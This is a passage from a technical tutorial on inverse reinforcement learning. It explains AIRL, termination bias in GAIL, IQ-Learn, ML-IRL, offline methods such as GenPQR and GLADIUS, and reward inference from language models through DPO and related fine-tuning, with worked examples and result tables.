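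The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

Summed over an episode, this equals the total of f plus the entropy bonus, so optimizing the policy means solving the forward problem with f as the reward.

To see what f converges to, set D equal to the best classifier, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ). This gives exp(f)/π = ρ_E/ρ, and therefore

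f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( ρ_E(s)/ρ(s) )

where π_E is the expert's policy. The last term corrects for states that the learner visits too often or too rarely. It vanishes when the learner matches the expert, which leaves f = log π_E. For a soft-optimal expert with α = 1, this is Q − V, known as the soft advantage. The classifier is again reduced to guessing, but this time D = 1/2 means that exp(f) equals the expert's action probability. In stay-or-leave, f is −0.80 for staying and −0.60 for leaving.

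We have already seen that these log probabilities reproduce the expert's behaviour but transfer badly to a new environment. This is why AIRL splits f into a state-only reward and a shaping term. The theory behind the whole method is a chain of claims, and Gleave and Toyer's derivation shows that some of them need much stronger assumptions than others:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The policy maximises f plus entropy | Nothing more |
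| f(s,a) converges to the soft advantage | Training reaches its global optimum |
| The discriminator's gradient equals that of MaxEnt IRL | Deterministic transitions, no discounting, and an f that is already a soft advantage |
| A function of the current and next state can equal the advantage | Deterministic transitions |
| The state-only part is the true reward plus a constant | All the conditions of the disentanglement theorem |

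The second-to-last claim can fail in a random environment because two actions with different advantages may lead to the same next state. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in that case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The claim about the gradient is also weaker than it looks, because f isn't guaranteed to be a soft advantage during training. Gleave and Toyer say this claim provides intuition for why AIRL often works but doesn't prove that AIRL converges.

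In the original 2017 experiments, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant in randomly generated MDPs with 16 states. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage instead, and a policy trained on this learned reward did only slightly better than chance after the transitions changed.

The harder tests changed a simulated environment between learning the reward and using it. In a maze where the researchers moved a wall, only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. In the other test, the researchers shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged robot after it had learned to run. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 by turning the robot to face forwards and crawling with its hind legs. GAIL's original policy scored −58.8, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. AIRL's reward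 therefore produced a new gait but was far from perfect.

When nothing changed, the two methods performed about equally well. These are the average scores from five runs with 50 demonstrations each:

| Method | Pendulum | Four-legged robot | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-path discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
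| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

The first row is an adversarial version of Guided Cost Learning, whose discriminator classifies complete paths. Fu and colleagues found that such a discriminator overfits and gives the policy little to learn from. Restricting the reward to states made transfer possible but halved the score on the half-cheetah. The true reward there may depend on actions, which a state-only reward can't capture.

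In a more cautious assessment from 2022, Gleave and Toyer report that AIRL had also worked on some Atari games, but call the connection between such methods and MCE IRL "far from exact". For example, people routinely use AIRL with discounting, although its objective matches that of MaxEnt IRL only without discounting. The Google Maps researchers did not use adversarial training, partly because it can be unstable and partly because they needed one reward that worked for every destination.

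### Rewards that depend on when the episode ends

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found a flaw, called termination bias, that affects how we should read these results. Most implementations stop counting rewards when an episode ends, which amounts to giving a reward of zero for everything afterwards. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going, whatever the discriminator has learned.

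In one test, they used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the robot received a reward of 0.69 for every step and no information from the demonstrations. It still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning. Staying upright is most of the task, so the robot can learn much of it from a constant positive reward.

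The same bias prevents learning when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the move back. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the learner's path earns 2.44, because the learner collects the reward for the first move twice.

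In stay-or-leave, suppose GAIL has no entropy bonus and unlimited data from the expert who stays 45% of the time. If the learner copies the expert exactly, both actions have a reward of 0.69, and staying forever is worth twice as much as leaving. The learner therefore stays more often. As stays become more common than in the demonstrations, the reward for staying falls and the reward for leaving rises. Staying forever and leaving are worth the same when the reward is 0.45 for staying and 0.90 for leaving, which happens when the learner stays 68% of the time. The guarantee that GAIL matches the expert fails here because it assumes that every policy makes the same discounted number of visits, which is true only if we also count the time after the episode ends.

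Other reward formulas have different biases. Some versions of GAIL use log D, which is always negative, so the agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's actions, which makes most rewards negative. The agent may then learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by learning a reward for the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode. They added this state to both the expert's and the learner's recordings and marked it so that the discriminator could recognise it. In stay-or-leave, the reward after leaving would also be 0.69 once the learner matched the expert. Leaving would be worth 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.39, the same as staying forever, so the reward would no longer push the learner away from 45%.

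With the correction, an agent controlling a robot arm learned quickly from 600 human demonstrations on two tasks, which were to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. Without it, the agent completely failed to learn. The full algorithm also reused old experience to train both the policy and the discriminator, which cut the practice it needed by a factor of about ten. The original GAIL had largely replaced the need for planning with a need for practice, which could take up to 25 million steps.

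Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length. A robot that falls over must then stay on the floor until the episode ends, and a constant reward gives every policy the same total. An algorithm can no longer score well without learning something from the expert. The older Hopper results lack this safeguard, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method has inferred a reward.

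## Learning rewards without an adversary

GAIL and AIRL can be unstable to train because the policy's reward changes whenever the discriminator does, and the discriminator has to keep adapting to the policy. One alternative is to learn a single Q-function that determines both the reward and the policy. Another is to maximise the likelihood, updating the reward and the policy in small steps. With enough recorded data, we can also estimate the reward by ordinary classification and regression.

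### One Q-function for both reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, started from the problem that Ho and Ermon had turned into GAIL. With the signs reversed, it is

max over r, min over π, of Σ ρ_E r − Σ ρ r − H(π) − ψ(r)

where ψ is the penalty on rewards. The soft values of a policy π under a reward r satisfy Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s′)], where V^π(s) is the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. Solving for the reward gives

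r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

The right side is the inverse soft Bellman operator. For a fixed policy, it pairs each reward with exactly one Q, so we can search over Q instead of r.

This change of variables simplifies the problem. The learner's return plus entropy, Σ ρ r + H(π), is just the soft value of the starting state. Garg and colleagues also chose penalties of the form Σ ρ_E (r − φ(r)), where φ is concave. The objective becomes

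Σ ρ_E φ( Q − γ E[V^π(s′)] ) − Σ p₀(s) V^π(s)

The policy now appears only through V^π. If φ never falls as its input rises, the minimising policy is the one with the highest V^π in every state. For a given Q, that policy is proportional to exp(Q), and its value V is the log-sum-exp of Q. Substituting it leaves a maximisation over Q alone:

J(Q) = Σ ρ_E φ( Q − γ E[V(s′)] ) − Σ p₀(s) V(s)

For each fixed policy, the earlier expression is concave in Q. J is the minimum of these expressions over all policies, so it is also concave and has no false maxima. In most of their experiments, Garg and colleagues used the quadratic penalty r²/(4α), where α sets the penalty's strength and is not the temperature. This penalty meets the condition on φ only while rewards stay below 2α. Using a neural network for Q can also introduce false maxima, because J is then no longer concave in the network's parameters.

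### Which reward IQ-Learn finds

Without a penalty, φ(r) = r, and the expert's flow equation reduces J to

Σ ρ_E (Q − V) = Σ ρ_E log π_Q

where π_Q is the policy proportional to exp(Q). This is the discounted log-likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises. The transition probabilities therefore affect the answer only through the penalty, and so does the choice among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well.

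In stay-or-leave, suppose the expert stays 45% of the time and we use a very weak quadratic penalty. IQ-Learn then reproduces the policy and returns the rewards with the smallest average square over the expert's visits. These are −0.42 for staying and 0.17 for leaving, while the true rewards are 1 and 3. A stronger penalty also distorts the policy. With α = 1, the fitted agent stays 50% of the time.

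The recovered reward depends on the dynamics. If leaving returns the agent to the start, IQ-Learn recovers rewards of −1.76 and 0.24 from an expert with the same true rewards. Someone who used the first pair, −0.42 and 0.17, in that environment would predict that the agent leaves 64% of the time, when it actually leaves 88%. Garg and colleagues acknowledged that this prevents straightforward transfer of the reward, and suggested training a separate reward model from Q.

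We recover the reward for an observed transition by computing Q(s,a) − γV(s′), which averages to r(s,a) over next states. On the Hopper robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This is strong evidence that they are useful in the original environment, but it doesn't show how they would transfer to others.

IQ-Learn can run offline, using only the demonstrations, or alternate between training and gathering experience. With continuous actions it also needs an actor network, because the log-sum-exp is hard to compute. On a scale where random play is zero, it scored three to seven times as high as SQIL on Atari games with 20 demonstrations each. SQIL is a simpler method that gives a reward of 1 for demonstrated behaviour and 0 for everything else.

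### Moving the reward and the policy together

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, kept an explicit reward and removed the inner loop instead. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, maximises the discounted likelihood. Each round makes one improvement to the policy and one to the reward:

1. Compute the soft Q values of the current policy under the current reward.
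2. Replace the policy with one proportional to exp(Q).
3. Sample one path from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. Move the reward parameters θ in the direction of the demonstration's discounted total of ∇r minus the learner's.

The nested algorithm would repeat the first two steps until the policy was soft-optimal. We test the shortcut in stay-or-leave, using exact averages instead of sampled paths. We start with a policy that stays half the time and a reward of θ = 0 for leaving, and use the same step size of 5. After four rounds θ is 0.989, compared with 0.993 for the nested algorithm and a correct value of 1.

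The shortcut works because the policy improves faster than the reward changes. One round of soft policy iteration multiplies the error in Q by at most γ, and a change in θ adds an error proportional to the size of the change. The policy therefore stays close to soft-optimal if the reward changes slowly enough. Zeng and colleagues proved that with K rounds and reward steps proportional to 1/√K, the average gap to the soft-optimal policy and the average squared gradient of the likelihood both shrink at the rate 1/√K.

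A small gradient guarantees the best fit only when the likelihood is concave, as it is for linear rewards. For other rewards, the algorithm may stop at a worse solution. The theorem also assumes that the reward varies smoothly with its parameters and that every policy settles into a single long-run distribution over states. It assumes exact evaluation of each policy, whereas the robot experiments used a few approximate soft actor-critic updates. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the guarantees to rewards represented by sufficiently wide neural networks.

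### Conflicting robot results

Both teams tested their methods on simulated robots, using a single demonstration. The table gives each score as a percentage of the expert's. For ML-IRL, we use the better of two versions, one whose reward depends only on the state and one whose reward also depends on the action.

| Task | GAIL, 2021 tests | IQ-Learn, 2021 tests | GAIL, 2022 tests | IQ-Learn, 2022 tests | ML-IRL, 2022 tests |
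|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 92% | 100% | 78% | 83% | 87% |
| Half-cheetah | 60% | 100% | 65% | 82% | 88% |
| Walker | 76% | 97% | 21% | 74% | 84% |
| Ant | 49% | 93% | 19% | – | 84% |
| Humanoid | 4% | 98% | 56% | – | 101% |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that ML-IRL outperformed the alternatives. They found IQ-Learn unstable, and copied its published scores for Ant and Humanoid because they couldn't reproduce them. But IQ-Learn's original scores, relative to each study's expert, are higher than ML-IRL's on four of the five tasks. GAIL's score on Humanoid rose from 4% to 56% between the two studies, so implementation details matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm. Both newer methods beat GAIL in every comparison, but the table doesn't show which of the two imitates better.

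The transfer test gives clearer evidence about rewards. It uses the four-legged robot from the AIRL experiments, and the researchers alter the robot's legs after the demonstrations. In one version, each method learns a reward on the original robot, then uses that reward to train a new policy on the altered robot. In the other, each method trains directly on the altered robot using the original demonstrations.

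| Method | Learned reward on the altered robot | Original demonstrations on the altered robot |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 | −11.8 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.4 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 | 188.9 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 187.7 | 221.5 |
| True reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

The method f-IRL learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. We would expect a reward that depends on the old dynamics to fail as IQ-Learn's did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, though, because a state-only reward helps with transfer by itself, and IQ-Learn's standard reward also depends on the action. Garg and colleagues also describe a state-only version of IQ-Learn.

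### Classification followed by regression

ML-IRL has to try out its policy, which is impossible for many medical or economic decisions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes GenPQR, a method that needs only recorded states, actions and next states.

We first train a classifier to predict the expert's action. The log probability it assigns to an action, u(s,a) = log π(a|s), is one of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, so it can serve as a pseudo-reward for comparing policies in the same environment. If we only need those comparisons, we need no further steps.

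To predict behaviour in a new environment, GenPQR also needs the average reward g(s) in each state to be known, with actions weighted by a chosen distribution μ. With a single anchor action, μ always picks that action.

With α = 1, every reward that fits has the form

r = u + c − γ E[c(s′)]

for some function c of the state. Averaging both sides over μ and writing W = −c gives

W(s) = Σ μ(a|s) ( u(s,a) − g(s) + γ E[W(s′)] )

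As with a single anchor action, this is a linear equation for the value of following μ, here with a reward of u − g. The corresponding Q values satisfy

Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γ E[W(s′)]

and the reward is r = Q − W + g.

In stay-or-leave, suppose we know that staying has reward 1. The distribution μ always stays, so W = log 0.450 − 1 + 0.5W, which gives W = −3.598. For leaving, Q = log 0.550 − 1 = −1.598. The reward for leaving is then −1.598 + 3.598 + 1 = 3, which is correct.

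In larger problems, fitted Q-evaluation solves the linear equation by repeated regression. Each round computes the target

u(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

for every recorded transition, using the previous round's Q on the right, and then fits a new Q to these targets. One observed next state per transition is enough, because regression averages over the randomness. DeepPQR, an earlier method, learns the anchor's value only from transitions where the expert took the anchor action, while GenPQR can use them all.

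### How errors reach the reward

The error bound for GenPQR separates mistakes in Q from mistakes in the classifier:

reward error ≤ √C₁ × [ error in Q + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × error in u ]

The errors are root-mean-square averages over the recorded data. C₁ is the largest ratio between μ's probability for an action and the expert's. C₂ multiplies C₁ by two further ratios, which measure how well the data cover the states μ would visit. If the expert takes the anchor action only 1% of the time in some state, both constants are at least 100. With γ = 0.9, the bound then multiplies the classifier's error by at least 910. The actual error may be much smaller, but choosing a common action as the anchor can reduce the bound.

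The bound also assumes that the expert takes every action with positive probability and that we know γ and the temperature. The regression adds more error if the chosen functions cannot represent the targets or if it stops too early.

The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR in a simulated environment with continuous states and an anchor action whose reward was zero. Both methods started from the same estimated policy. With 200 recorded paths and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 paths and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 made the anchor rarer, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

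In another test, GenPQR took the average reward in each state from a separate set of paths that included outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 of these paths, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it used the anchor instead. With only 100, there was no clear difference. All the experiments used deterministic transitions, so they don't show how well the regressions work with random ones.

The least-squares method of Belomestny and colleagues requires no anchor, but it needs averages over next states. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method approximates these averages with a finite set of basis functions. The approximation error shrinks as p^(−β/d), where p is the number of functions, d is the number of state dimensions and β is the smoothness of the transition probabilities. With β = 2 and 20 dimensions, halving this error takes about 1,000 times as many functions.

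### Confidence intervals

A flexible classifier can predict well and still bias the quantities calculated from it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* adds a correction that removes the leading effect of errors in the estimated policy and transitions. If the initial estimates converge quickly enough, the corrected estimates have errors of order 1/√n for n recorded paths, and their confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

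Stay-or-leave is simple enough that we can use the observed frequencies without a correction. Under the pseudo-reward, always leaving is worth log π(leave) − 2 log π(stay) more than always staying. This difference is 1 for the true policy. If we estimate it from 1,000 independent choices, 45% of them stays, the standard error is about 0.10, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.2. The paper's method extends this kind of calculation to neural networks and to questions such as how much an expert would lose if some actions were removed.

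### Fitting the choices and the Bellman equation at once

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* combines the two stages. Its algorithm, GLADIUS, trains Q to minimise the sum of two losses. The negative log-likelihood makes exp(Q − V) match the expert's choices. The squared Bellman error, applied only to the anchor action, requires

Q(s,b) = r(s,b) + γ E[V(s′)]

where b is the anchor and r(s,b) is its known reward. Only the true Q minimises both losses, so with unlimited data the minimum of their sum identifies it in every state the expert visits.

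*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains that when transitions are random, a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the Bellman target but a biased estimate of the squared Bellman error. Suppose the anchor has a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 4. With γ = 0.5, the correct Q is 1. Comparing Q with half the value of the sampled next state gives an error of −1 or +1, so the average squared error is 1 even at the correct answer. The excess is γ² times the variance of V(s′), so minimising the sampled loss wrongly favours values that vary little across next states. Estimating IQ-Learn's quadratic penalty from single next states introduces the same bias.

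GLADIUS corrects the bias by training a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict the average of V(s′), and subtracting γ²(V(s′) − ζ)² from the loss. In the example, ζ is 2, so the correction is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the loss at the correct Q is zero. The reward is then Q − γζ. This is still formally a min-max problem, but the second network is trained by ordinary regression rather than against a policy.

The combined loss is not convex, but for suitable linear models and sufficiently wide neural networks it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, the squared norm of the gradient is at least a constant times the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss, so training can't get stuck at a local minimum with a higher loss. If the model can represent the true Q, the paper proves that the root-mean-square error in Q has one term that shrinks as N^(−1/2) with the number of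 observations N and another that shrinks as T^(−1/4) with the number of training steps T.

The main test uses a simulated version of Rust's bus problem, with 100 decisions per bus. The table gives the average percentage error in the reward. Rust's method and ML-IRL had an advantage because they were given the transition probabilities and the linear form of the reward.

| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
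|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's nested fixed point | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| ML-IRL | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ, which groups similar states | 4.92 | 1.55 | Ran out of memory |
| Behavioural cloning | 80.55 | 72.17 | 46.45 |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13 | 112.98 | 119.18 |

GLADIUS scores better partly because the score gives most weight to low mileages, where nearly all the data are. At a mileage of 10, which the expert never reached in the 1,000-bus data, the true reward is −10. GLADIUS estimates −9.36 there, and Rust's method estimates −10.12. IQ-Learn's error doesn't fall with more data because its objective doesn't use the anchor's known reward, so it can learn a wrong reward that still explains the choices.

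With 1,000 buses, adding 100 irrelevant variables to the state raised GLADIUS's error to 11.35%. Methods that list every state or estimate all transition probabilities could not handle a problem of that size.

The paper also argues that cloning is better than IRL when we only want to copy the expert, since it solves an easier problem. Its results on three small control tasks are less decisive than it suggests. GLADIUS scored slightly higher than cloning on the lunar-lander task with one or three demonstrations, and all methods balanced a pole perfectly. Zeng and colleagues found that cloning from one demonstration on Hopper reached less than 1% of the expert's score. Copying may be an easier statistical problem when there is plenty of data, but small errors can still compound when there is little.

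### What each method needs

| Method | Practice in the environment | Coverage by the recorded data | What selects the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Optional | Offline, it learns only from states the expert visited | The penalty |
| ML-IRL | Yes | A few demonstrations can be enough | The form of the reward |
| GenPQR | No | Every action, and the states that μ would visit | A known average reward in each state |
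| GLADIUS | No | Every action in the states the expert visited | A known anchor reward in each state |

None of these methods requires the transition probabilities in advance. ML-IRL and the online version of IQ-Learn sample transitions by acting in the environment, while the offline methods use the recorded next states. Zeng and colleagues (2023) took another offline approach, learning a transition model and running maximum likelihood inside it. According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, such models become very hard to estimate as the number of state variables grows, and the 2023 method is guaranteed to find the best fit only for linear rewards.

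Predicting behaviour after a change may still require a transition model. If a company offers customers a new discount, an analyst can add its value to the inferred rewards and run offline reinforcement learning on the old records. If the company changes its recommendation system, the old records no longer show what follows each action, so the analyst must also model the new transitions.

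## Inferring rewards from language-model behaviour

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat writing as an MDP. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, define a state as the prompt plus the text so far, and an action as the next token. Each transition adds the chosen token to the text, and a special token ends the response. Rewards are usually not discounted (γ = 1), which works because responses have a limited length.

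The transitions are deterministic, so trajectory entropy and causal entropy differ only by the entropy of the prompts, which the model doesn't control. The path formula that was wrong for the gamble is exact here. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result implies that maximum likelihood and min-max IRL also agree on any sample, provided we take the recorded prompts as the starting states. These simplifications no longer hold if the model searches the web or waits for a user's reply, because outside events then determine part of the next state.

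### A penalty for leaving the reference model

An ordinary entropy bonus would suit text badly, because most tokens produce nonsense at any given point. Fine-tuning instead penalises departures from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective is

E[ Σ ( r(s,a) − α log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) ) ]

The penalty is α times the KL divergence from π to π_ref. Splitting the logarithm turns the objective into an ordinary entropy bonus with a reward of r + α log π_ref, so the soft Bellman equations still apply. If Q(s,a) is r(s,a) plus the value of the extended text, they give

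V(s) = α log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

When we multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a response y to a prompt x, the intermediate values cancel:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/α)

Here r(x,y) is the total reward of the response. Solving for it gives

r(x,y) = α log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + V(x)

The reward is therefore a log-ratio of two policies, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

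We can check this with the last turn of stay-or-leave, treating "stay" and "leave" as one-token responses with rewards of 1 and 3. Suppose the reference model stays 90% of the time and α = 1. The weights are 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01, so the trained model stays with probability 0.55. The log-ratios of trained to reference probabilities are −0.49 for staying and 1.51 for leaving, which differ by 2, as the rewards do. An observer who assumed a plain entropy bonus would infer that staying has the higher reward, because the trained model stays more often than it leaves.

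### Preferences instead of demonstrations

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses the log-ratio to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The data are preferences rather than demonstrations, collected by asking people to choose the better of two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). RLHF usually fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model on it with reinforcement learning.

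Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the log-ratio for the reward. Both responses have the same prompt, so V(x) cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the policy:

−log σ( α log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − α log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. Minimising this loss trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

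In the example, people prefer leaving to staying with probability σ(2) = 0.88. With α = 1, DPO fits the policy found earlier, which leaves only 45% of the time because the reference model rarely leaves. Halving α raises this to 86%. The designer chooses α. The labellers' inconsistency sets the scale of the reward, which demonstrations alone can't determine.

### Logits as a soft Q-function

The 2023 derivation treats a whole response as one action. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss token by token. If we include α log π_ref in Q, the optimal policy is exp((Q − V)/α). Language models already compute token probabilities in this form, from scores called logits. Every language model is therefore soft-optimal for some reward, with its logits as the Q-function. The log-ratio for a single token is

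α log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

which is the reward plus potential shaping.

The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they altered a correct summary of a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed at the tokens with the errors and little elsewhere, although the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. This result is encouraging, but it is qualitative and comes from a few examples.

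Even a perfect fit would not reveal how the reward is divided among a response's tokens. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so any two ways of dividing the responses' total rewards among their tokens differ only by potential shaping, which does not change the policy. For example, a reward of 2 at the end of every good response produces the same policy as the same 2 spread over its tokens. Behaviour can reveal the total reward for each response, up to a constant for each prompt, but only if we know α and the reference model.

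High log-ratios can also be misleading. Beam search, which looks for a more probable summary by keeping several candidates at a time, raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15% when it kept five. Keeping more candidates produced much longer summaries that won less often, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimising the learned reward.

### What supervised fine-tuning already infers

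Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to assign high probability to expert responses. It is behavioural cloning, so it is a kind of min-max IRL with rewards of the form α log p. Similarly, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the logits from ordinary next-token training are the optimal Q-function for an offline IRL problem, under certain assumptions that include near-optimal training data. It calls the reward we can extract from these logits "endogenous".

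Training the model on this reward does not change it if we keep the entropy bonus, because the best policy is then the model we started with. Without the bonus, the best policy always picks the most probable token. In our example it would always stay, although leaving has the higher true reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this tendency triviality bias and reduces it by comparing a specialist model with a generalist one instead of using the specialist's probabilities alone.

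Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, looked for a reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under the KL-regularised policy. One of their algorithms, IRFT, uses the log-ratio as the reward. The gradient of its objective is the average of

∇ log π(y|x) − ∇ log π(ỹ|x)

where y is a demonstration and ỹ is the model's own response. The average of the ∇ log π(ỹ|x) term is zero when ỹ comes from the current model, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The exact gradient is therefore the same as for SFT. IRFT behaves differently in practice because it reuses older samples and passes the log-ratios through a logistic loss, as DPO does.

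The results are consistent with IRFT being a modest change to SFT. On six standard benchmarks, Pythia 1.4B averaged 37.27 both before and after SFT, and 37.69 after the best IRFT run. Zephyr 7B, which had already been through SFT, rose from 59.48 to 61.03 with IRFT. SPIN, an earlier method that is a special case of IRFT, reached 61.02.

The other algorithm, RFT, trains a separate reward model. RFT beat SFT on 10,000 dialogue demonstrations with Pythia 1.4B, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Li and colleagues also give an example where a separate reward can matter. The reference model is uniform over three possible responses, and the only demonstration is the third response. SFT gives that response a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2 and α = 1, IRL gives it 0.79 and the others 0.11 each. The difference between SFT and IRL comes entirely from the limit on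 the reward.

### Penalising large rewards

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the reward with a penalty. They rewrote IQ-Learn as SFT plus one extra term:

−log π(a|s) + λ( V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′) )²

The expression in brackets is the recovered reward, so λ sets the penalty on large rewards. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT. The method can use the demonstrations alone. For the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL.

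The experiments used T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model, on summarisation, school mathematics and translation. Compared with SFT, IQ-Learn improved task scores slightly and the diversity of responses more. Also training the model on its own samples increased diversity further but barely changed the scores. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can't delete a bad token, so it has little opportunity to learn to recover from mistakes.

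They also measured how well the total recovered reward of a response predicted its quality, using rank correlation. This version of IQ-Learn included some of the model's own samples:

| Task | Quality measure | IQ-Learn | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Word overlap with the reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Similarity to the reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics | Correct answer, with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

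IQ-Learn's rewards clearly contain useful information, but the comparison puts SFT at a disadvantage. Adding a constant to all the logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged but changes the recovered rewards, and SFT does not determine these constants. Responses to different prompts may therefore have very different total rewards for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing responses to the same prompt would be a fairer test.

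### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restricted the reward much more. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers, which cover its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish expert responses from the model's own. The log of the classifier's probability that a response is the expert's serves as the reward for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

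The main test used Qwen2.5-3B and 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or children. A Gemini model judged responses to 800 new prompts. The table shows how often each method beat the original model, ignoring ties:

| Training | Adults | Children | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| SFT, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
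| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| PARED without SFT | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

DPO treated the expert responses as preferred and the model's own as rejected. PARED improved on SFT by almost seven percentage points without new demonstrations, though it did use outside information in the form of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Using those scores directly as the reward made the model worse than SFT alone, so the classifier seems to have learned something useful from how the experts' responses combined the features.

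This conclusion doesn't hold for every model. With Gemma 3-4B, SFT won 50.1% of comparisons and PARED after SFT won 61.8%, but using the scores directly won 75.9%. With Qwen on another dataset, SFT won 56.1%, PARED after SFT won 66.6%, and PARED without SFT won 71.7%. All these results depend on one automated judge, which may favour certain styles or lengths.

A small reward is also easier to inspect. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it, it rewarded length. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate after SFT was only 58.1%. Retraining the classifier on the model's recent responses kept the average near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate in the table.

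### Rewards from reasoning traces

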